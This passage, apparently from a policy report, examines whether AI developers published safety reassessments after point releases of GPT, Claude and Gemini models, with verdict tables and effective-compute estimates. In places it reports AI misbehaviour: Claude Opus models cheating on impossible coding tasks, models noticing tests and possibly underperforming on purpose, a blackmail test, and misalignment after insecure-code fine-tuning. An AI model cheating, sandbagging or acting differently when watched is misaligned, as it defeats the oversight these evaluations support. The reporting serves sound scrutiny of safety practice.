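The most detailed standard for judging such reports comes from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It applies to benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities and has 28 criteria in six groups:

- the threat that the test relates to
- how its designers built and graded it
- elicitation
- the model's performance
- a human or other baseline for comparison
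- how the developer interpreted the results

A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The criteria most relevant to updates are whether the developer identifies the exact model version, says which safeguards were active during the test, and describes the elicitation in enough detail.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could score well by describing a bad test thoroughly, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. None of the criteria covers whether the framework required the test. The standard also gives credit only for information in the document itself, which penalizes an addendum that relies on an earlier card. A reviewer of an update should read the two together and check that each detail taken from the earlier card still applies.

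In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately before all three settled any disagreements. They then invited the companies to comment. For the best-reported test in each report, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Opus 4 report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19.

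No report met seven of the criteria. None fully described the elicitation, and none specified which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. The second omission matters for updates because a reader who doesn't know which score would have changed the conclusion can't tell how close a small gain has brought the model to that score.

Reed and colleagues also found a case in which a test's format had hidden an improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reviewer with only OpenAI's system card would have concluded that o3 had gained nothing in virology.

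The study is small, covers one risk area and is by three of the people who wrote the standard. The reports also predate the standard, so the developers could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time, so the average report was probably worse.

Broader surveys are less informative about reassessment, because a developer can document a model thoroughly at launch without disclosing enough for outsiders to follow later changes. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) used an automated system to score the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. Safety evaluation and critical risks made up 45% of the score. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most developers were below 60%. Yet xAI earned only 15 of 37 points on Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard for disclosing later changes.

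Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of nine companies published safety figures, but only Anthropic named the fixed snapshot it had tested. OpenAI's GPT-5 card, for example, has results for "gpt-5-thinking", while customers use a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card does not specify whether the two are the same.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist on which developers of downloadable models would mark whether they had repeated their safety tests after distillation or preference tuning (a kind of post-training). If addenda included the same checkbox for each risk area, reviewers would have to infer much less than they do now.

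### Four verdicts

The reviewer can combine the evidence from the document with the earlier work on dates and capability gains. In the last column of this table, the developer of Heron 4.1 has a 4x trigger and no time limit has run out.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not required on public evidence | The whole plausible range of the gain is below the trigger, and no other condition applies | A gain of 1.2x to 2x |
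| Required and shown | The update met a trigger, and the developer published tests of the changed model in every area the framework covers, with a conclusion for each threshold | A gain of 4.5x to 6x, and a full system card |
| Required and not shown | The update met a trigger, but the developer did not publish such tests and conclusions | A gain of 4.5x to 6x, and only a blog post |
| Cannot be told | The plausible range includes the trigger, or the trigger depends on a judgement that the developer has not published | A gain of 2.5x to 6x |

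A finding of "required and not shown" describes only the public record. An unsupported statement that staff ran the tests does not change the finding, but the reviewer should report the statement alongside it.

Sometimes a developer publishes a full assessment even though outsiders can't tell whether the update required one. The verdict is still "cannot be told", because it concerns that requirement, but the reviewer should add that the tests took place. The o1 update of 17 December 2024 gets the same verdict, but the case is less reassuring because OpenAI's beta framework required tests after any non-trivial change in capability, and OpenAI called the new version improved without saying by how much.

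### When there is no document

Critics often treat a missing document as a sign that the developer skipped the tests. This sign is stronger when the developer usually publishes the tests it runs. Suppose a reviewer is initially 80% confident that staff ran a required reassessment, and the developer publishes half of its reassessments. If no document appears, the reviewer's confidence should fall only to (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2), or 67%. If the developer publishes 95% of its reassessments, it should fall to 17%. OpenAI promises results only for "major deployments", so the first calculation is probably the better guide for its smaller updates.

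A missing safety document does not show that an update was too small to need one. Staff may have expected a small gain and not measured it, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone did.

Before recording that no document exists, the reviewer should check the launch post, the developer's list of system cards and the baseline model's card, where the developer may have added a note. It also helps to date the finding and check again a few weeks later. A reviewer who stopped checking o1 in the week of its release would have missed OpenAI's explanation of which version it had tested.

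## Worked case: GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's later point releases

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card and had no plans to write one. Spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo said that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Outsiders can check much of this case because OpenAI published benchmark scores at launch and explained its decision more fully a month later.

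### Two releases under two frameworks

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* announced GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. *OpenAI replaces GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 family plus o3 and o4-mini* describes them as cheaper equivalents to GPT-4.5 and updates to GPT-4o, so a reviewer could use either older model as the baseline.

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 under the beta version of its Preparedness Framework. It released version 2 the next day and first applied it to o3 and o4-mini. Some press reports incorrectly placed the GPT-4.1 launch after the framework changed.

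The beta framework's rule on non-trivial changes and 2x gains depends on how much a model has changed. In version 2, coverage depends partly on whether a release is labeled a "frontier model", so Amdo's explanation fits version 2 better than the beta.

Version 2 did apply to the ChatGPT release a month later. On 14 May, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and gave all users GPT-4.1 mini, as The Decoder's *OpenAI brings its new GPT-4.1 model to ChatGPT users* describes. Version 2 covers new deployments as well as new models, so a reviewer has to check the April API release and the May ChatGPT release separately.

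### What the scores imply about a 2x gain

OpenAI advertised "major gains in coding and instruction following" over GPT-4o. To convert its scores into effective compute, a reviewer can run Epoch AI's curve backwards. If the old model scored s₁ and the new one s₂ on a benchmark with slope α, the gap in index points is:

gap = [ln(s₂ / (1 − s₂)) − ln(s₁ / (1 − s₁))] / α

GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-4o scored 33.2%. In log-odds, these scores are 0.18 and −0.70, a difference of 0.88. The table below assumes that each benchmark's slope lies between the two quoted earlier, 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. Dividing the difference by these slopes gives a coding gap of 4.2 to 11 index points. At 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gap is equivalent to a 2.9x to 16x increase in compute. AiNews gives the other scores and the differences from GPT-4o.

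| Benchmark | Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Implied gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 33.2% | 54.6% | 2.9x to 16x |
| MultiChallenge | Following instructions over several turns | 27.8% | 38.3% | 1.8x to 4.5x |
| Video-MME | Answering questions about videos | 65.3% | 72.0% | 1.5x to 2.7x |

Only the coding range lies entirely above 2x, though its lowest estimate falls to 1.9x if a tenfold increase in compute is worth 15.2 index points, the highest of the three values used for Claude Opus. GPT-4.1 therefore probably crossed the 2x threshold in coding, and may or may not have crossed it in general ability.

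Coding matters here because OpenAI had used SWE-bench Verified in its severe-risk tests of o1. GPT-4.1 scored higher than o1 and o3-mini in OpenAI's launch results as well. OpenAI had therefore published one result from a test it used under its framework, but it presented the result as a selling point and gave no conclusion about risk.

The comparison with GPT-4.5 is less reliable. AiNews repeats a claim that GPT-4.1 leads it by 26.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. This would put GPT-4.5 at 28%, below the older GPT-4o, so a reviewer should check the claim against GPT-4.5's own launch scores. If the true lead were ten points smaller, the same method would still give a gain of 2.2x to 8x.

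The result also depends on which version of GPT-4o is used for comparison. At the launch, OpenAI said that many of GPT-4.1's improvements had "been gradually incorporated into the latest version" of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, according to Neowin's *OpenAI announces GPT-4.1, its "smartest model for complex tasks"*. The Decoder's journalists later tried both models and found GPT-4.1 less chatty but otherwise on par with the newest GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 would therefore look like a minor update next to that version, but a comparison with the GPT-4o that OpenAI first assessed would also include everything the company had added since.

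The beta framework called for tests after any non-trivial change. OpenAI's launch post described a gain as major, so the company could hardly treat it as trivial under the framework. A reviewer therefore does not need to determine the exact multiple.

### The critics' case and OpenAI's reply

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told TechCrunch that system cards are the industry's main tool for transparency about safety testing, though companies publish them voluntarily. Amdo gave a reason for not publishing a card but did not say whether staff had tested GPT-4.1 for dangerous abilities. OpenAI itself decided that the model was not at the frontier, and it gave outsiders no severe-risk results to check that judgement against.

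The White House commitments add little to the critics' case. They covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier, and R&D World reported at the time that GPT-4.1 appeared to trail Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 on several science, reasoning and coding benchmarks.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a fuller reply on 14 May. Maginative's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT* quotes his main points. He said GPT-4.1 built on the safety work for GPT-4o and performed "at parity" with it on standard safety evaluations. He also said that GPT-4.1 added no new modalities (kinds of input or output) or ways of interacting with the model, and that it "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence". He concluded that the safety considerations, though substantial, differed from those for frontier models.

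Parity on everyday safety tests does not show what a model can do, as the previous section explained. The point about modalities is accurate, but GPT-4.1 could take in up to 1 million tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. A longer context can help a model work through a large codebase, which is relevant to cybersecurity.

The comparison with o3 is a better argument. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had found that o3 did not reach the High threshold in any area, so a model weaker than o3 in all three areas would not reach it either. GPT-4.1 was therefore probably below High. But "intelligence" is a general description, and OpenAI published no GPT-4.1 scores in biology, hacking or AI research that would support the comparison in each area. The public also could not have made the comparison when GPT-4.1 went on sale, because OpenAI did not publish o3's results until two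 days later.

Heidecke's reply addresses the test in version 2, which is whether a model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, so it is relevant to the ChatGPT release. The beta framework's test was instead whether capability had changed, and a model can change a great deal while remaining weaker than its developer's best one. OpenAI could answer that the beta framework was meant to track its most capable models, and that tests of o1 and o3 served that purpose.

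### The Safety Evaluations Hub and outside tests

On the day of Heidecke's reply, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a website for results from its internal safety tests, and promised to publish such results more often. The hub covered refusals of harmful requests, jailbreaks, factual errors and conflicts between instructions. It helps outsiders notice if a model's everyday safety gets worse, but it is no evidence that OpenAI reassessed severe risks, so it falls under the "everyday safety results only" grade.

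Outsiders had begun testing GPT-4.1 in April. Owain Evans, an AI researcher at Oxford, reported that when his team fine-tuned it on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers substantially more often than GPT-4o did after the same fine-tuning. SplxAI, a start-up, ran about 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o.

SplxAI sells security testing for AI products, so it benefits when a popular new model looks unsafe. Evans had no such product to sell, but he had helped discover the effect he was testing for, which gave him a professional interest in finding it again. Both results cast some doubt on GPT-4.1's parity with GPT-4o, but they do not help determine whether it had come closer to a capability threshold, because neither test measured the abilities covered by the Preparedness Framework.

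### Verdicts on GPT-4.1

| Question | API release in April, under the beta framework | ChatGPT release in May, under version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Was a reassessment required? | Required and not shown | Cannot be told |
| Did OpenAI carry it out? | Cannot be told | Cannot be told |
| Did OpenAI have to publish the results? | Not required on public evidence | Cannot be told |

The first verdict for April is based on OpenAI's broad promise to catch non-trivial changes, and the probable 2x gain in coding supports that verdict. OpenAI may well have run the tests, since it routinely tested its larger releases and evidently used SWE-bench Verified in its work on GPT-4.1. OpenAI did not promise in the beta framework to publish results, so the missing system card did not itself breach the framework.

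In May, whether the requirement applied depended on whether GPT-4.1 had a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, or had gained more capability than OpenAI expected. Heidecke's comparison suggests that OpenAI would say the model had no plausible chance of reaching a threshold, but the company did not publish an assessment of either condition. Its promise to publish applied to "major deployments", and it had not said whether adding a model to ChatGPT's menu counted as one.

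### The GPT-5.1 addendum

OpenAI documented its next numbered update better, releasing GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking on 12 November 2025 with an addendum to the GPT-5 system card.

Most of the addendum concerns everyday safety. OpenAI had added tests for conversations with people who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. It compared GPT-5.1 Instant with two versions of its predecessor, from 15 August and 3 October. The new model did better than the August version on every test of prohibited content, but slightly worse than the October version on four of them, including mental health and emotional reliance.

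The severe-risk section is a single paragraph. OpenAI continued to treat the models as High in biology and chemistry, with the same safeguards as for GPT-5. For cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, it wrote that tests of "near-final checkpoints" showed no plausible chance of reaching High. This wording matches the general rule in version 2, so OpenAI appears to have been deciding whether the framework required more work.

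OpenAI reports having tested GPT-5.1 in two areas, but outsiders cannot check its conclusion because it gave no scores, did not name the tests and did not describe how the launched models differed from the near-final ones. Outsiders also cannot tell how close the models had come to Critical in biology. The verdict on whether a full reassessment was required is "cannot be told", with some evidence that limited tests took place.

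### The record from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2

The table lists the main documents. "Severe-risk tests" means tests of the new version itself. Entries marked "unconfirmed" need checking against the full document.

| Release | Date | Document | Severe-risk tests | Threshold decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | None published | None |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | Addendum | Cybersecurity and self-improvement, without scores | All three areas |
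| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Update to the GPT-5 card | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | System card | Yes | High in cybersecurity |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | System card | Unconfirmed | Safeguards for High in cybersecurity |
| GPT-5.6 family | 9 July 2026 | System card | Yes | All three areas |
| GPT-5.6, August versions | 6 August 2026 | Separate system card | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
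| GPT-5.6-Cyber | August 2026 | Launch post, with a card to follow | Cybersecurity | High in cybersecurity |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | System card | Yes | Critical in cybersecurity |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September 2026 | Appendix to the Astra card | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, October update | 7 October 2026 | Separate update | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October 2026 | Addendum to the Astra card | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
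| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 30 October 2026 | Addendum | All three areas | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | System card | All three areas | All three areas |

The type of document is a poor guide to how big an update is. OpenAI issued the GPT-5.2 document as an *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and stated that its safety approach was largely unchanged. Three months later it gave GPT-5.4 Thinking its own card, because this was its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main model for comparison and explains that there is no GPT-5.3 Thinking. Readers therefore know the baseline, but GPT-5.2 Thinking may not have had a full assessment itself.

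OpenAI also became clearer about its reasons. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it rated all three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. It had published the same decisions before the general release in a preview card, where it explained that Sol and Terra could find software flaws and write parts of exploits, but in tests could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. Outsiders can dispute that reasoning, which they could not do with GPT-5.1's single paragraph.

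A month later, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models but kept the old versions of Sol and Luna in Codex, its coding tool. Two different models then shared the name GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called them the July and August versions in its document for the August update to GPT-5.6. It had not distinguished between its GPT-4o updates in this way.

OpenAI released the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber before publishing its system card. The company said it had evaluated the model's hacking abilities before the launch, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). The Next Web reported that OpenAI rated the model High, below Critical, and planned to publish the card later. A reviewer checking on launch day would therefore have found the rating but not the system card.

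### GPT-6 Astra and its smaller relatives

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that the model might have crossed a threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, it said it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. The full card followed on 3 September.

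The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a dated log of later edits. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test that staff had set up wrongly. As in the o3 card, the comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI originally assessed.

OpenAI covered related releases in appendices to the same card, one on GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September and another a week later on Dots, its always-on agents. Dots is based on Astra, so the existing assessment covers much of the risk. But agents that run continuously can use a model's abilities in new ways, which may count as a changed condition of use under version 2.

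Two shorter OpenAI documents followed in October: *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. Both include sections on everyday safety, jailbreaks, health advice, factual errors and alignment. These sections are useful, but a reviewer needs results for the three areas in the Preparedness Framework.

GPT-6.1 Terra also shows how hard it can be to choose a baseline. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* called the model a significant step up from GPT-5.6 Terra, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity. The new model scored 15 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Terra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks. On the same benchmark, it matched GPT-6 Astra, which had reached Critical in cybersecurity, at a tenth of the price per token. That match is a reason to look for a separate decision on cybersecurity, though it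 doesn't show that Terra is as good as Astra at hacking.

An addendum can contain a much fuller assessment. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, has sections on all three areas and eight on individual biological tests. One of these tests uses the harder virology format that had revealed o3's improvement over o1.

OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but cancelled the release after internal tests found that the model did not meet the company's safety and alignment standards, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). This is good evidence that OpenAI tests point releases before launch and sometimes acts on the results. The reported reason concerned safety and alignment in general, so the cancellation doesn't show whether staff had also finished the dangerous-capability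 tests.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, together with the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. It called Astra "our new frontier model" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That description brought Astra under version 2 of the framework and so required an assessment, despite the possible gap in the general rule for models already rated Critical. OpenAI had used the same criterion to excuse GPT-4.1 from a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

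OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Astra was also the first model released outside the company to reach High in AI self-improvement, a level Sol did not reach. Rojas reports that Astra scored 22 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on one of OpenAI's exploit-development tests.

The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests OpenAI used to judge each threshold from those it ran for information only. Biology has one set of tests for High and another for Critical, so readers can see whether OpenAI looked beyond the level the model had already reached. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that scores fell slightly on the High-level biology tests and rose slightly on net on the Critical-level ones. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), he doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating in biology, but worried that they might have recognised the tests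 and deliberately underperformed.

Outside testers help confirm the dates. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, got access on 26 October, received updated versions on 6 November and sent OpenAI its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in biological ability and no distinct jump. SecureBio also found that an early version, with the external filters off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all.

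SecureBio states that the versions it tested shared one underlying checkpoint and differed only in their safeguards. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI said some early reviewers missed last-minute improvements to the models. If those improvements included further training, test results from an earlier checkpoint could slightly understate what the launched model can do. The verdict is still "required and shown", because OpenAI published tests and a conclusion in every area.

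### Whether the documentation improved

OpenAI's documentation of its flagship releases has improved. It published nothing on severe risks for GPT-4.1, one paragraph for GPT-5.1, and separate tests of each threshold for GPT-6.2. It also labels versions more clearly and dates its corrections.

Factors other than a new attitude to updates may explain some of the change. OpenAI's models crossed more thresholds during this period, and the company must explain its safeguards when a model is rated High or Critical. The reporting duty in California's SB 53 also took effect in January 2026. Longer cards are not necessarily complete, either. Mowshowitz, reviewing the GPT-5.6 card, considered it a light read that lacked much of what Anthropic's cards contain.

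The record is weaker for cheaper models and for updates to models already in service. OpenAI now publishes documents for many of these, but a reader may have to get through pages of routine safety results to learn whether anyone retested the model for severe risks. OpenAI could fix this by stating, in a few lines at the top of each addendum, which model was last fully assessed, the measured gain in each area, and why a new assessment was or was not needed.

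## Worked cases: Claude and Gemini point releases

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and answered in an addendum published the same day whether its safety framework required a new assessment. OpenAI had left the same question about its own framework open for GPT-4.1, which it had released less than four months earlier without a safety document.

### The Claude Opus 4.1 addendum

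Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was in force when the company released Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) sets out the two conditions that would have made the model "notably more capable": a 4x gain in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. It states that Opus 4.1 met neither condition relative to Opus 4, so the policy did not require new tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), published that May, contains the full assessment of Opus 4, which serves as the baseline.

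Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 anyway and described the tests as voluntary. Opus 4 already had ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, so staff mainly checked whether the new model was still well below the next level, ASL-4. A model would reach that level if it could substantially help a state biological weapons programme or do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

Anthropic ran only automated tests on the model. It left out trials with human participants, experts' attempts to misuse the model, one of two suites of AI research tasks and a survey of how its employees used the model. It also gave low priority to tests on which earlier models had scored near the maximum. Government testers did not examine the model before its release, and Anthropic referred readers to the testers' earlier work on Opus 4.

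| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative biology questions | 0.47 | 0.48 | Not stated |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.84 | 0.86 | Not stated |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.72 | 0.67 | Not stated |
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 | 21 |
| Speed-up of language model training | 2.99x | 2.84x | 4x |
| Reinforcement learning on text | 0.625 | 0.425 | 0.9 |
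| Hacking exercises solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 | None set |

Opus 4.1 also did slightly better on two of six computational biology tasks. On four of the six, every model tested scored below the level that would begin to concern Anthropic's outside partners.

### What a reader can verify

Dates are enough to check the six-month condition. Opus 4.1 came out 75 days after Opus 4. Six months would have passed by then only if Anthropic had finished assessing Opus 4 before 5 February 2025, more than three months before releasing it.

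The 4x condition is harder to check because Anthropic gives no figure for the gain, but public scores support its conclusion. The estimate from Epoch AI's index was about 1.4x, and Anthropic's own results are consistent with that. Using the method applied to GPT-4.1, the rise in software problems solved corresponds to a gain of 1.2x to 1.7x, and the rise in hacking exercises solved corresponds to 1.3x to 2.0x. Both ranges are rough because each depends on about two extra solutions.

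One customer reported a larger gain. In Anthropic's launch post, the coding company Windsurf says the model improved on Opus 4 by one standard deviation on its test of junior developers' work, about as big a step as from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4. But this is one company's test of ordinary programming, and it can't outweigh several smaller gains on tests closer to the risks.

Readers have to trust Anthropic on the rest, because outsiders can't repeat most of the tests, which are internal, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it decided that the gain was below 4x. The policy defined the 4x gain by automated tests in risk-relevant areas, so staff needed some such tests to reach a decision. The "voluntary" tests may have been the same ones. In *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, thezvi took Anthropic to mean that the card and all the testing were optional. That is right about the card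 and the fuller tests, but not about the tests needed to apply the 4x definition.

Some of the tests are too noisy to reveal a modest gain. The best score in reinforcement learning fell by about a third, although nothing else suggests that Opus 4.1 was a weaker model. Anthropic attributes the model's lower scores to normal fluctuation, but fluctuation of that size could also hide an improvement. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that Opus 4.1 was far from the thresholds than that it had gained less than 4x.

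Anthropic does not say which model snapshot produced the capability scores. For one test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it says it used versions "extremely similar, but not identical" to the released ones. It also noticed slightly more signs that Opus 4.1 suspected it was being tested, and acknowledged that this could make its assessments less valid.

The addendum also shows how comparing two cards by hand can mislead. While preparing it, Anthropic found an error in the Opus 4 card, which said that Opus 4 had cheated 5% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, even when told not to. The correct figure was 19%, and the figure for Opus 4.1 was 18%. Anthropic corrected the older card on 2 September, so anyone who compared the two documents in August and missed a footnote would have concluded that cheating had more than tripled.

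### Claude Opus 4.8 under version 3 of the policy

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, two days after version 3.3 of its policy took effect. The test under that version was whether the model was significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic had already publicly analysed.

In the 244-page system card, Anthropic reports new tests covering chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment, the three areas named in the trigger. It concludes that Opus 4.8 "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model it had given only to selected organisations. It says the risk of catastrophe remains low with its current safeguards.

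This differs slightly from the trigger's wording, but if it is true, the trigger was not met, because a model that does not go beyond Mythos Preview cannot be significantly more capable than it. The argument also depends on Anthropic having already published an analysis of Mythos Preview's risks.

Outsiders will find the comparison hard to check because the rule calls for comparing Opus 4.8 with the strongest model Anthropic has analysed, and most people had no access to that model. They can test Opus 4.8 against its predecessor, Opus 4.7, which it beat on nearly every benchmark. Anthropic also found Opus 4.8 somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cybersecurity tests run with safeguards off.

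Anthropic could therefore release several public models, each much better than the last, without having to produce a separate analysis, as long as all of them were less capable than the withheld Mythos Preview. This is partly reasonable, because an analysis of the stronger model covers what a weaker one can do, but it doesn't cover who can use the model. An ability that poses little risk when only a few vetted organisations have access may pose more when anyone can pay for it.

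The wording change two days before the release probably made little practical difference. Under version 3.2, Anthropic would have compared Opus 4.8 with the models in the latest Risk Report. If the latest was still the February report, which predates Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 might well have needed a published discussion. Anthropic could have put that discussion in the system card, where it published its test results and conclusions anyway.

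### Three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, labelled it "experimental" and published no model card. It replaced the model twice in the next eleven weeks.

| Date in 2025 | Release or document | Severe-risk results |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Experimental version (03-25) | None |
| 16 April | First model card | None, though Google mentions the tests |
| 28 April | Longer model card | All four areas, for the March version |
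| 6 May | Preview version (05-06), with an updated card on 9 May | Some cybersecurity tests rerun, other areas carried over |
| 5 June | Preview version (06-05) | None found for this version by name |
| 17 June | Stable release of the 06-05 version; a longer report followed in late June | In the longer report, a finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached no critical level |

The first edition of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, lists tests under the Frontier Safety Framework among those "held prior to release" but gives no results from them. Its safety scores cover only content policies and the tone of refusals, so they fall under "everyday safety results only". Fortune quoted a governance expert who called the safety information "meager".

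The first severe-risk results for Gemini 2.5 Pro came on 28 April, 34 days after the model's release, according to TIME. The 9 May edition of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) covers weapons, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and deceptive alignment (a model's ability to evade oversight). The March version of the model reached no Critical Capability Level in any of these areas.

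Google gave no test dates, and in the May edition it dropped its statement that the evaluations took place before release, writing only that staff had conducted them. It also moved the framework tests into their own section, where it added that results for Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. A developer would need that argument if it released a model before finishing the tests. The changes may be routine tidying, but the cards don't establish that the severe-risk tests were complete by 25 March.

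### How Google decided what to retest in May

Google sets an "alert threshold" well below each critical level. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model developed before its next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. The March version stayed below the alert threshold in three areas, but in cybersecurity it crossed the one for helping people with serious attacks. Google wrote that revisions "in the next few months" could reach the critical level, and promised to test more often and speed up work on safeguards.

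When the May version came out, Google reran part of its cybersecurity tests and entered "N/A" for the other three areas. The new version solved 22 of 48 hacking challenges, and the old one solved 21. The new version did slightly worse on the easy challenges and slightly better on the medium ones, and both solved 4 of the 12 hard ones.

This is a sensible way to use testers' time, and Google explained its choice more clearly than most developers do. The general benchmarks also support the choice. One coding score rose from 70.4% to 75.6%, while scores in science, mathematics and image understanding fell by a few points or less. These changes are clearly not an "exceptional increase", the phrase used in version 2.0 of the framework.

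The weak point is the assumption about future models, because Google published neither the width of the buffer nor the interval between its regular tests. A later variant in the same model family cast doubt on that assumption. On 1 August, Google published a card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which uses more computation to reason. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) discloses that Deep Think crossed the alert threshold for weapons, and that the company could not at first rule out that the model had reached the critical level. Further analysis showed that it had not.

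In about four months, the model family went from below the alert threshold to a result that Google could not at first distinguish from the critical level. The assumption held, but Google knows this only because it tested the variant.

### The June version

The June update has the weakest record of the three, although it was probably the biggest improvement. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (Jun 2025)* lists this version at 146 points on Epoch's capability index, where the May version has 141. Google made this five-point gain in 30 days, while the frontier takes about four months to rise as much. The gap is equivalent to a 3.5x gain in effective compute at the middle slope used for the Claude models, and 2.1x to 5.7x across the three slopes. The true range is wider because the scores also have errors.

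Google's framework had no numerical threshold for "exceptional", so five points in a month might or might not count. Google's statement about cybersecurity is a better reason to expect new tests, because Google had said this kind of revision might reach the critical level.

In *Gemini 2.5*, an announcement from the same month, Google made the June version the stable model and gave users of the May version until 19 June to switch. Google also reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached a critical level in any area. Three versions had carried that name, and the finding does not specify which one was tested. A reader could count it as a reassessment of the June update only if each result included the version identifier.

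Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, has a single entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro, dated 27 June 2025, and does not mention the April and May editions.

### The "experimental" label and the parliamentarians' letter

The missing card drew criticism within days. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because it was an experimental release. She said Google wanted to collect feedback from a limited release and improve the model before the production launch, when it would publish a card. She added that Google had already run safety tests. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) sets out the critics' case that Google had broken promises made to the American government and at international summits.

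Google had already opened the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, and had written on X that it wanted to get the model to more people "asap". The "experimental" label would have been a fair defence only of a small trial with volunteers who knew the model's limits.

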